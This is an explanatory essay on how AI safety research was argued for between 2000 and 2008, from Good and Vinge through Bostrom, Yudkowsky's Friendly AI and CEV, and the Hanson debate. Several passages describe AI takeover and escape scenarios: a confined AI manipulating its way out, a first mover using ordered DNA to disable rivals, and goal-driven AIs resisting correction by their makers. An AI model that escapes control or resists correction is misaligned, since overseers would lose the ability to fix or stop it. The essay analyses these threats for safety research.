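# How the value of AI safety research has been argued for since the early 2000s

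## What an argument for AI safety research has to show

AI safety research is technical work meant to make advanced AI systems behave as their makers intend and to keep them from causing catastrophe. Since 2000 a small number of people, joined later by large companies and funders, have argued that doing this work in advance could make advanced AI turn out well. This claim is hard to check because, if a disaster didn't happen, nobody could easily tell whether the research had prevented it or whether it was never coming. So anyone deciding whether to pay for the work, or to spend a career on it, has to reason from premises about the future, and much of the disagreement since 2000 has been about which of those premises are true.

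### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Many early writers expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence through an "intelligence explosion". Because designing AI is intellectual work, an AI that was good enough at it could design a better AI, which could then design an even better one. In AI safety research, "capabilities" means what an AI system can do, as distinct from whether it does what its makers intend.

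Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The term is fairly recent, and in the early 2000s people spoke instead of Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals are good for people and stay good as it improves itself. The two ideas overlap but differ, because an AI that pursues its makers' goals could still harm people if those goals are harmful.

The worry behind both words does not depend on a malicious machine. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives the example of a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The programmers had mistakenly let a subgoal (get more computing power) replace the real goal. The same paper introduced the term existential risk for a risk that could wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or do drastic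 and lasting damage to its potential. Bostrom's later paper, *Existential Risk*, refers instead to the potential for "desirable future development". The word "desirable" matters for AI because a superintelligence that outlived humanity would itself be intelligent life from Earth.

Two more terms come from economics and charity evaluation. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability of that result. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 10 lives. Counterfactual impact is the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a researcher works out in 2010 how to prevent a fault in AI systems, but engineers at an AI company would otherwise have worked it out in 2020, years before the fault could hurt anyone. The earlier discovery then has almost no counterfactual impact.

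### Good, Vinge and Joy

The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than any organisation devoted to it. According to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the British statistician I. J. Good had described the process by 1959, along with the need to give the machines involved goals friendly to humans. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The argument therefore included both hope and worry from the start, though Good gave the worry only half a sentence. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the twentieth century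 ended.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted that passage and complained that Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was speaking at a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. Most of the paper's argument concerns what people could do about it, and it works largely by elimination:

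- Laws against building such machines would fail. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first.
- Physical confinement would fail too. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release.
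- Building rules into the machine's mind would not last. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

That left what Vinge called "the freedom to establish initial conditions". People could not stop the avalanche, but they might affect how it started. Vinge added that the right nudge might not be clear. He suggested putting more effort into joining people and computers through better interfaces and networks, which is very different from research on an AI's goals.

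Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the opposite view of bans. His April 2000 *Wired* article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Dixon, in *Manifest Technology*, reported that Joy wanted a broad public discussion of the danger, including the possibility that scientists would voluntarily give up some lines of research, which Joy called relinquishment. Technological optimists answered quickly. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. More (2000), in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, dismissed worldwide relinquishment as obviously unrealistic.

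Bostrom reached a conclusion similar to Vinge's, but argued for it more carefully. If a technology has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or large factories, no ban on it will be fully effective, and for some technologies a single violation could cause an existential catastrophe. But governments and researchers have some influence over the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. AI safety research fits that description well. It also addresses Bostrom's point that trial and error is useless against existential risks because nobody gets to learn from the first failure. If people can't prevent the technology or correct their mistakes afterward, they have to do the safety work beforehand.

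This is a respectable argument, but it depends on the other options really being closed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation in the field, no longer thinks they are. It now holds that the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until somebody has solved alignment, which is fairly close to what Joy wanted.

### The organisations

That institute began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI says that its first goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and that it dropped this goal within about three years. It took its present name in 2013.

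Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. It brought philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists together to study existential risk and related questions. It closed on 16 April 2024, after what its closing statement describes as years of administrative difficulty with the Faculty of Philosophy.

GiveWell researches charities and recommends those where it thinks a donation does the most good. Its partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, grew into Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017, *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving*). Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

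The last group is the companies that build the most capable AI systems, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They employ safety researchers, and their finances increasingly affect the budgets of everyone else in the field. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described the next wave of safety grants as dependent on two stock market listings. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If those plans hold, much of the money for reducing AI risk will come from the commercial success of companies building AI.

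### Five conditions

For safety research to be worth its cost, five things have to be true:

1. Advanced AI comes.
2. It goes badly by default, that is, if nobody does the extra work.
3. The work lowers that risk.
4. Others would not have done the work in time.
5. The work does not add as much danger as it removes.

A person can accept four of these and still reasonably refuse to give any money. Someone certain that AGI is coming and will be dangerous may think the problem is too hard for anyone to make progress on, or expect AI companies to solve it for commercial reasons.

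The conditions also differ in how well they can be tested. The first can be checked by waiting. Good's forecast for the twentieth century failed, and the period Vinge forecast runs until 2030. The second is much harder to test, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Bostrom responded by defining "risk" as the best subjective estimate available at the time. Some of the builders of the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but on Bostrom's definition the risk was real in 1945, because people then could not rule it out. In the same paper, Bostrom put the probability of an existential disaster from all causes combined at no less than 25%, and called the figure a subjective opinion.

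Early advocates could meet the fourth condition fairly easily. Bostrom remarked in 2002 that scholars had written more about how the dung fly lives than about existential risks. The condition is much harder to meet once large companies employ safety teams.

All five conditions fit into one formula:

Net expected lives saved = L × A × C × R × S − H

L is the number of lives at stake. A is the chance that advanced AI is developed, and C is the chance that it then causes a catastrophe if nobody does the extra work. R is the share of that risk the work removes. S is the share of the work's effect that nobody else would have brought about. H is the harm the work does, in expected lives. The formula is a way to compare the cases, not any one author's model. Some participants in these debates distrust multiplying guesses together.

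But professional funders do reason along similar lines. *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) lists three criteria for choosing a cause: importance (how many individuals it affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little money it already attracts) and tractability (how much further progress the funding can buy). Importance roughly corresponds to L × A × C, tractability to R and neglectedness to S, but none of the three corresponds to H. Coefficient Giving also says that formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants are less informative when the goal is something like lowering the probability of global catastrophe, so it relies more on qualitative comparison in those cases.

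### An invented example

This example of a research programme uses made-up numbers. Eight billion people are alive. Advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 10% chance of killing everyone. The programme reduces that 10% risk by 0.1% in relative terms, to 9.99%, and half of the reduction would not have happened without the programme.

Eight billion lives times 50% is 4 billion, and 10% of that is 400 million expected deaths. The programme prevents a thousandth of them, or 400,000, but half of those would have been prevented anyway. It therefore saves 200,000 lives in expectation.

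For comparison, Coefficient Giving credits its global health grants with saving over 100,000 lives. The imaginary programme would save about twice as many in expectation (200,000) while barely changing the odds. Real estimates of lives saved per dollar have been higher than this. But the health figure comes from grants to programmes with evidence that they work, while the 200,000 comes from multiplying four guesses, of which R is the weakest. If the true reduction is 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the programme saves 2,000 expected lives. The world gets only one transition to advanced AI, so nobody could tell from the outcome whether the odds beforehand were 9.99% or 9.9999%.

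The programme could also have a harmful side effect. Techniques that make an AI do what people want also make it a better product, which attracts investment and may bring dangerous systems sooner, before anyone is ready for them. If this raises the risk from 10% to 10.1%, it adds 4 million expected deaths (0.1% of 4 billion lives), far more than the 200,000 lives the programme is expected to save. Even if half of that harm would have happened anyway, the remaining 2 million is ten times the benefit. An increase from 10% to just 10.005% would be enough to cancel the benefit.

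This is why the sign of the effect became a central dispute. If H is zero, an advocate who has overestimated R by a factor of a hundred has still backed something that helps a little, but one who has overlooked H may have backed something that makes things worse. People also disagree about what belongs in H. Bostrom argued in 2002 for getting superintelligence early, on the grounds that its dangers would have to be faced at some point anyway and that it could help against other threats, such as nanotechnology. On that view, if safety research happens to speed up AI, that may count as a benefit. Someone who thinks alignment needs decades of preparation would count it as a harm.

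Larger stakes do not settle the matter either. Many advocates would say that 8 billion is far too low a value for L, because extinction would also prevent any later generations from living. Including them enormously increases the benefit, but it multiplies the 4 million and the 200,000 by the same factor.

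## The Singularity Institute's first plans, 2000–2004

The Singularity Institute, the first organisation devoted to AI safety, began by trying to make AI arrive sooner. When it opened in July 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty and had been thinking about self-improving AI for about three years. On its tax forms the Institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* shows that it kept this wording through 2006. Yudkowsky later said that Friendliness, the safety part of that purpose, started as a backup in case the main argument for building a superintelligence turned out to be wrong.

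### The premise that intelligence brings morality

Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, reconstructed the main argument. It went roughly like this:

1. Either some things really are right, or nothing is.
2. If some things are right, a superintelligence will work out what they are better than people can, and will do them.
3. If nothing is right, then it can't be wrong to build a superintelligence, whatever it does.
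4. So building a superintelligence is the right thing to do if anything is.

Anyone who believes the machine will supply its own morality will want to build it as fast as possible. On this view, extra safety work has no purpose, and people have no good reason to fight over who builds the machine, since it would do the same right things whoever switched it on.

Step 2 assumes that a mind that discovers what is right will be moved to do it. Yudkowsky later concluded that the argument relied on an undefended assumption that "right" means "backed by an argument that would persuade any possible mind". Another of his posts, *Could Anything Be Right?*, points to a second gap. A superintelligence would need a procedure for finding out what is right, and it is unclear where that would come from if nobody put it into the original program. Step 3 is also weak, because people who think that life has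 no cosmic meaning still mostly prefer not to be killed.

Yudkowsky thought of that last objection in 2000. Brian Atkins, a co-founder, was paying for the Institute and would presumably want to stay alive whether or not life had a meaning. Yudkowsky did not want Atkins to fund something he would regret. So Yudkowsky began working out a fallback morality that programmers could build into an AI, expecting to fix a small flaw in an otherwise sound argument.

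### Creating Friendly AI

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which is nearly as long as a book, covers any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including one that later far exceeds human ability. Locking up such an AI or feeding it false beliefs might work for a while, but Yudkowsky expected these measures to fail completely in the long term. The AI would therefore have to want to be Friendly, and to keep wanting this as it rewrote its own code.

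Yudkowsky also thought that the programmers were nearly certain to make mistakes, so the design had to recover from them. His main idea was that the AI should treat the programmers' words as evidence about a goal that lies outside it, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. If a programmer told it to prevent pain, for example, it would try to work out what the programmer was after and could revise its view later, whereas an AI that took the sentence itself as its goal might sedate everyone. Yudkowsky conceded that no number of correct statements would repair a structural flaw in the goal system itself, so the AI must also be able to recognise faults in its own design.

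One proposal was a safeguard that any programmer could add to a self-improving program. For example, a program that normally made about 1,000 improvements to itself in a day would stop improving itself and alert the staff once it reached 50,000 unreviewed improvements. At 51,000, it would save its state and shut down. Yudkowsky called this a makeshift, but it was more protection than researchers had when they switched on Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb. They had relied only on Eurisko being too weak to become dangerous.

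Why do any of this before AGI exists? Yudkowsky gave several reasons:

- **The deadline.** An AI can begin to improve itself rapidly once it has enough computing power and enough skill at rewriting its code. Whether anyone has made it Friendly by then makes no difference to the timing. Yudkowsky planned for a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours, which leaves no time to start the work afterwards.
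- **Computing power.** Faster computers make it easier to build an AI by brute force, but they don't make it easier to understand how to build a Friendly one. As computers improve, less and less able people can build the dangerous kind. Yudkowsky thought that in the end somebody might create an AI by accident.
- **The price.** Yudkowsky expected even a project in a great hurry to need at least ten times fewer programmer-hours for Friendliness than for the rest of the AI. A careful team would then lose little ground to a careless one.

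The point about computing power is the most interesting of these because it turns an argument for safety research into an argument for haste. Yudkowsky concluded that the best time to build Friendly AI was as soon as computers allowed it, because the gap in difficulty between building AI and building Friendly AI would widen every year. But while ten more years of chip design might make AI easier to build, ten more years of research might also make Friendliness easier to understand. Yudkowsky had no estimate of which would move faster. The low cost estimate also had little support, since it was a prediction of the theory the paper was proposing.

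Yudkowsky also argued against the alternatives. He thought regulation would fail because nobody could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and whose requirements a court could check. Legislators would probably settle for something like Asimov's Laws, the built-in rules that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Bill Joy had proposed that we give up the technology, and Yudkowsky objected to the word "we", because humanity has never been united enough to give up anything of the kind. He also argued that people who can't bear any risk may choose a larger one. In his example, they prefer a plan with a 5% chance of escaping all danger and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk of catastrophe (85.5% overall) to a plan with a 20% risk.

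The remaining option was "selective support", which meant choosing which technology should come first and speeding up its development. Unlike a ban, this does some good even when few people join in. The Institute chose Friendly AI, partly because a Friendly AI could help people handle nanotechnology. It therefore counted faster AI development as a benefit, provided the AI was Friendly.

### The change of mind

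By 2001, the case for speed no longer depended on the idea that intelligence brings morality. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) criticizes his thinking in this period as finding new justifications for the same old plan. He writes that he still treated friendliness as something one did "just to be sure", and did not yet really believe that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

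In 2002 Emil Gilliam read a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter on general intelligence and remarked that the AI in it looked very much like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that human engineers probably couldn't build anything completely alien. An unfinished science-fiction story changed his mind soon afterwards. In the story, a physical device forces a chosen outcome to happen without doing any thinking. Yudkowsky compared the device with natural selection and human intelligence, and saw that each of them pushes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

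In an AI of this kind, one part predicts which actions lead to which results, and another part ranks the results. Improving the predictions doesn't change the ranking. The same machine will pursue human happiness or paperclips, depending on which ranking its makers give it. So a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly without being motivated to follow it. Yudkowsky re-examined an AI design from 1997 and concluded that, so far as it was coherent at all, it would have wiped out humanity and filled the universe with general-purpose tools that nobody would use.

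In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that the earlier plans had included careful arguments for going ahead without full knowledge, on the grounds that the Institute was the best available project and that delay had risks too. He later realized that the best available project could still kill everyone, and adopted a new rule: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." Following it meant admitting to other AGI researchers that one was not ready to write code, and losing a good deal of status.

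Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that a team that insisted on doing the safety work first would probably not be the first to build powerful AGI, because he expected making AI Friendly to take longer than building it. He also doubted that anyone could solve the problem without a concrete AGI design. Another commenter replied that there is no point in building AGI sooner unless you know that the plan leads to a good outcome. I find it hard to see either argument as wrong.

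If no team can be careful enough to be safe and still win the race, the remaining option is to stop everyone from racing.

Sources disagree about when the change happened. MIRI puts it at around 2003, and some encyclopedias say 2005. Yudkowsky dates the realisation to late 2002, but says he is unsure of the order and even the year of these events, and one commenter remembered most of it happening a year earlier. The Institute announced the chapter's draft in April 2002, and Gilliam's remark and the science-fiction story came after it, so late 2002 is very likely right for Yudkowsky personally. The Institute followed in 2003, when it cancelled Flare, a programming language it had been developing to help build a superhuman AI. The 2005 date probably comes from its move from the Atlanta area to California in February of that year. The wording of its official mission stayed the same throughout,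 so it doesn't help date the change.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The Institute still intended to build a superintelligence with a small team of its own, so it needed to say what the machine should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the machine should do what humanity would want under better conditions. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known.

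Yudkowsky extends this from a simple fact to everything people might learn. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act only where these improved wishes agree. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote. The AI should need much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. For example, suppose people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but perhaps a good reason to stop people from destroying it. If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to work out, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

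This keeps part of the Institute's original hope, because the machine still does moral thinking that people can't do for themselves. But the thinking now starts from what is in human minds, which gives an answer to the question of where the machine would get its procedure. Bostrom had suggested something similar the year before in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed asking a superintelligence to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time.

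Yudkowsky warned readers not to get too interested in which goal to give an AI. Choosing a good one was necessary, he argued, but the hard part was the technical work of specifying any goal at all without wiping out humanity. An AI that programmers train to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Until somebody could prevent such failures, the designers' intentions would make no difference to the outcome, and arguing about them was premature. In 2001 Yudkowsky had hoped to win "cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin", but by 2004 he was asking whether humanity could put up a serious fight at all.

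### Bostrom's arguments for speed and for care

Bostrom was making a parallel case in philosophy journals and conference papers, and also argued for both caution and speed. The 2003 paper on ethical issues ends with the advice to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". It restates Bostrom's 2002 argument for getting superintelligence early in terms of which technology arrives first. People face only the risk from superintelligence if it comes first and turns out well, but they face the risks from both technologies if nanotechnology comes first.

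This argument leaves out the possibility that safety researchers could use a delay to make superintelligence less dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk to humanity's survival is 20% from superintelligence and 5% from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the risk from nanotechnology, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 95% of 80%, or 76%, so hurrying is better. But if researchers use the delay to cut the risk from superintelligence to 15%, the chance becomes 95% of 85%, or nearly 81%, and waiting is slightly better. So "as soon as possible" is good advice only if the extra time would not make superintelligence much safer, and safety researchers hope that it would. The advanced nanotechnology that Bostrom feared has also not arrived in the two decades since, which weakens the case for having hurried.

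Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, also from 2003, concluded that people who want to do the most good should care about safety far more than about speed. Delay would still be a great loss. If humanity could one day settle other galaxies, every year of delay wastes starlight that could have supported enormous numbers of lives. But galaxies last for billions of years. If a good future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of its value, while an existential catastrophe would lose all of it. Cutting the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about ten million years.

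The conclusion depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom acknowledged that someone who cares only about people alive today has much more reason to hurry, since those people will die if the benefits come late. If future people count too, the two papers from 2003 are consistent, but barely. An early superintelligence is worth having if it lowers the total risk, but enjoying its benefits sooner counts for almost nothing. If a fifty-year pause made superintelligence even slightly safer, and nothing else went wrong in the meantime, *Astronomical Waste* would favour the pause.

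In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Yudkowsky's selective support was similar, except that he had little faith in slowing anything down. Bostrom's principle is hard to apply to AI because superintelligence might protect people from every other danger, but it might also kill them. It is clear how to apply the principle only if researchers can make progress on safety without also making progress on AI itself. In 2001 the Institute meant to advance safety and AI together. After 2002 Yudkowsky wanted the safety problem solved first, which fits Bostrom's principle better.

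### Whether an AI would keep its goals

Both writers also needed a reason to think that early design work would last. A superintelligence could rewrite itself completely, so its makers' choices might not matter for long. Bostrom answered that an agent judges every option by its current goals, including the option of changing those goals. For example, an AI that wants paperclips wouldn't choose to want stamps instead, because it expects that it would then make far fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2001 with the example of Gandhi, who was free to become evil but wouldn't choose to, because he could see that people would get hurt.

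If this is right, the first superintelligence's initial goals may determine the future, and work on those goals beforehand could be very valuable. But the argument depends on several assumptions about how the AI works.

Bostrom stated the most important condition for an AI to preserve its goals, which is that it must have a definite goal structure with a clearly identified top goal. Humans may not have a top goal, which is one reason their values drift and they sometimes welcome the change. A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, writing as Roko, accepted that an agent built to maximise a fixed quantity would not knowingly change that quantity, but saw no evidence that other kinds of mind would turn into such agents as they modified themselves. Developers of today's language models, for instance, shape them with examples and feedback and don't write a top goal into them.

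The argument also covers only deliberate changes. An AI might damage its goals through a bug or misjudge what a new version of itself will do, and Yudkowsky listed keeping a goal intact through self-modification as a separate technical problem. In 2004 he called it "relatively straightforward" in theory, though MIRI later spent years on the mathematics of agents that modify themselves. People can also change the AI's goals if it isn't powerful enough to stop them. Sometimes adopting a new goal serves the old one. An AI that values paperclips has a good reason to start valuing stamps if somebody credibly threatens to destroy every paperclip unless it does.

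Bostrom treated the need for an explicit top goal as a reason to build AI with one. This is good advice only for designers who have chosen the right goal. Bostrom himself wrote that an AI that wants only paperclips would "resist with all its might" any attempt to correct it, and Yudkowsky thought that the programmers would almost certainly make some mistake. The 2001 design was meant to avoid this problem with an AI that would keep its wish to find out what Friendliness really is but stay willing to change its current idea of the answer.

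## The argument that the first superintelligence decides the outcome, 2006–2008

By 2004 Yudkowsky wanted a small team to build a Friendly superintelligence before anyone else built a dangerous one. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", he gave his reasons for a tiny charity to take this on even though governments and universities had far more people and money. He drafted the paper in 2006 and published it as a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Muehlhauser later listed the paper as a core reading for *AI Risk and Opportunity*.

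The strategic part of the chapter runs like this:

1. An AI's ability will probably jump sharply at some point.
2. The first AI to make the jump will therefore probably settle the outcome for everyone.
3. So somebody has to make an AI safe only once and in one place, but on the first try and before anyone builds a careless one.
4. A small, well-funded technical team could do this, while a political campaign probably couldn't hold everyone else back.

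### Why ability might jump

Yudkowsky's main comparison was with the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The pile's behaviour depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. The team steadily added layers of uranium and graphite. While k was below 1, the radiation rose a little whenever Fermi pulled out a control rod and then levelled off. At k = 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky suggested that self-improvement has a similar threshold. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, one improvement produces about 1,700 in total before the process dies out. If each leads to 1.0006, the process never has to stop. Programmers making steady progress could therefore see a sudden leap in the AI's abilities.

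The comparison is better evidence for a threshold than for speed. At k = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. Fermi's rounds lasted a tenth of a second on average, so doubling took roughly two minutes. An AI that needed a minute for each round would double its rate of improvement in 19 hours, but one that had to run a month-long experiment each time would need 96 years. A fast takeoff therefore requires short rounds or a k well above 1. Yudkowsky expected an AI to be quick because electronics are much faster than neurons. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, but this wouldn't help much if it then had to wait a month for a result.

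He had other reasons to expect a sudden jump in AI ability. Natural selection acted fairly steadily on our ancestors' brains for millions of years, and a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but at some point our ancestors' power over the world rose sharply. A promising prototype might also attract another $100 million, enough to buy a thousand times as much computing power. And people may misjudge how close an AI is to surpassing humans, because they think of a village idiot and Einstein as opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. Among all possible minds the two are almost the same, so an AI that had seemed stupid for years might quickly pass both.

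Yudkowsky considered sharp jumps more likely than not, though he said he couldn't calculate the probability. If he was right, safety work had to begin before AI arrived, as he had argued in 2001, and almost nobody had begun. He wrote that AI researchers in 2007 did not even see Friendliness as a missing part of their problem. He named one exception, a section in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. This neglect was good evidence that others would not do the work soon.

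### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate:

- A unanimous strategy fails catastrophically if a single person or small group defects. A worldwide ban on AI research would be one.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group to act, such as most voters in a country or most countries in the United Nations.
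- A local strategy needs enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a specific task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that strategies requiring everyone's cooperation never work. Those requiring most people's cooperation sometimes do, he argued, but they take decades and luck, and history books mostly leave out the movements that failed. He considered raising $100 million hard, but much easier than changing world politics. He did not favor controls on computers either. Governments can guard plutonium, but he argued that the raw materials for AI were already in every wristwatch and dishwasher, and that only a lack of knowledge prevented the danger.

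Which kind of strategy can succeed depends on what powerful AIs are able to do to people and to each other. Yudkowsky stressed that nobody gets to choose this, any more than they choose the speed of light. He described four cases:

| Can a single hostile AI destroy humanity? | What can Friendly AIs do? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The first one can't | A majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones | Get most developers to build Friendly AIs (majoritarian) |
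| The first one can't | Even one, working with human institutions, can fend off any number of hostile ones | Build one Friendly AI at some point (local and easy) |
| Yes, if it is the first past some threshold | The first one past the threshold can stop hostile ones | Build the first one, and make it Friendly (local and very hard) |
| Yes, even if Friendly AIs already exist | None can stop people from building more AIs | Everyone has to refrain for ever (unanimous and hopeless) |

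The third case is what Yudkowsky called a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first reaches some key threshold. The threshold need not be self-improvement. In one of his examples, one of two nearly equal AIs works out how to design proteins three days before the other and uses this to get nanotechnology six hours earlier, which is long enough to disable its rival. In another, the first AI to absorb the internet's computers keeps everyone else off them. He also offered humans as a precedent. Chimpanzees are very close to us in evolutionary terms, but we reached the threshold slightly earlier and ended up with all the technology.

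The protein example depends on a chain of events that he admitted was only something he had thought of. In about a week, the AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes molecules to order, tricks or pays somebody to mix the results, and gets a crude machine that can build better ones. AI systems can now predict the shapes of most proteins and help design new ones, and no takeover has followed. This suggests that solving protein folding is not enough for a takeover, but it doesn't refute the scenario, which also requires a very fast general mind with a reason to carry it out.

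Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2008) called the chapter probably the most important in the collection, but found its claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible. The reviewer thought the argument survives because it requires only an important first-mover advantage, which depends only weakly on speed. This is partly right, since a project that grows slightly faster than its rivals will eventually dwarf them. But if that takes ten years instead of ten days, the rivals can copy it, steal from it, join forces or persuade a government to step in, so the first mover would have an advantage but might not decide the outcome.

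The weakest step of the argument is the last, from the first-mover effect to the case for a small team. Comparing $100 million with the price of a global campaign accounts only for the cost of trying. The local strategy is better only if the team also has a reasonable chance of success, and Yudkowsky described its task as "a technical challenge of extreme difficulty". The team has to finish first and get the design right, and as Legg pointed out, a careful team will probably not finish first.

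### If no jump comes

Yudkowsky wanted the case for safety research to hold even if AI intelligence never jumped sharply. He argued that planning for a jump is the cautious choice, and compared it to designing a bridge for trucks, which can then also carry cars. An AI that stays Friendly while becoming vastly more intelligent in a week should also stay Friendly if it takes twenty years, but methods that work for AIs that improve slowly may fail completely on ones that improve quickly. If no jump came, people could switch to making most AIs Friendly, and the technical work "should leave us better off, not worse".

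This is sensible, but the research has to apply to the kind of AI that people end up building. Yudkowsky considered neural networks a poor basis for an AI that keeps its goal as it rewrites itself, because nobody can see how they reach their decisions. He feared that the field would end up with powerful, mature techniques that were no use for building Friendly AI. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks with no explicit goal for a goal-preserving method to protect, though general warnings about badly chosen goals still apply to them.

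Switching is also harder than it sounds because, by Yudkowsky's own account, a majoritarian strategy takes decades. If a group works only on the local strategy for twenty years and then notices that AI is improving gradually in many places at once, it will have some useful theory. But the laws, the habits of sharing safety methods and the public support will exist only if other people have built them.

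### Hanson's case from economic history

In late 2008 Yudkowsky defended the idea of a sharp jump against Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who wrote for the same blog. MIRI published their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving itself.

Hanson thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. But he doubted that one AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of this below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

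Hanson even expected growth to speed up enormously. He argued that it had sped up suddenly about four times, when animal brains (roughly 600 million years ago), humans (2 million), farming (10,000) and industry (200) arrived. If the pattern continues, another such change may be due, after which the economy would double in between a week and a month. But the gains from the more recent changes were spread widely. One early form of life seems to have wiped out all the others, but no single farmer or factory owner came close to taking over the world. Hanson thought this was mainly because knowledge had become harder to keep from competitors, who could copy each other and increasingly shared standards that made copying easier. Firms that buy from each other also share in each other's success.

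Hanson's favourite test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed an audience its first computer mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Hanson asked what odds anyone should have given this team of taking over the world, since it understood the century's most powerful invention years before nearly everyone else and was using it to improve its own work. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. If so, an AI project that cuts itself off from everyone else will fall behind.

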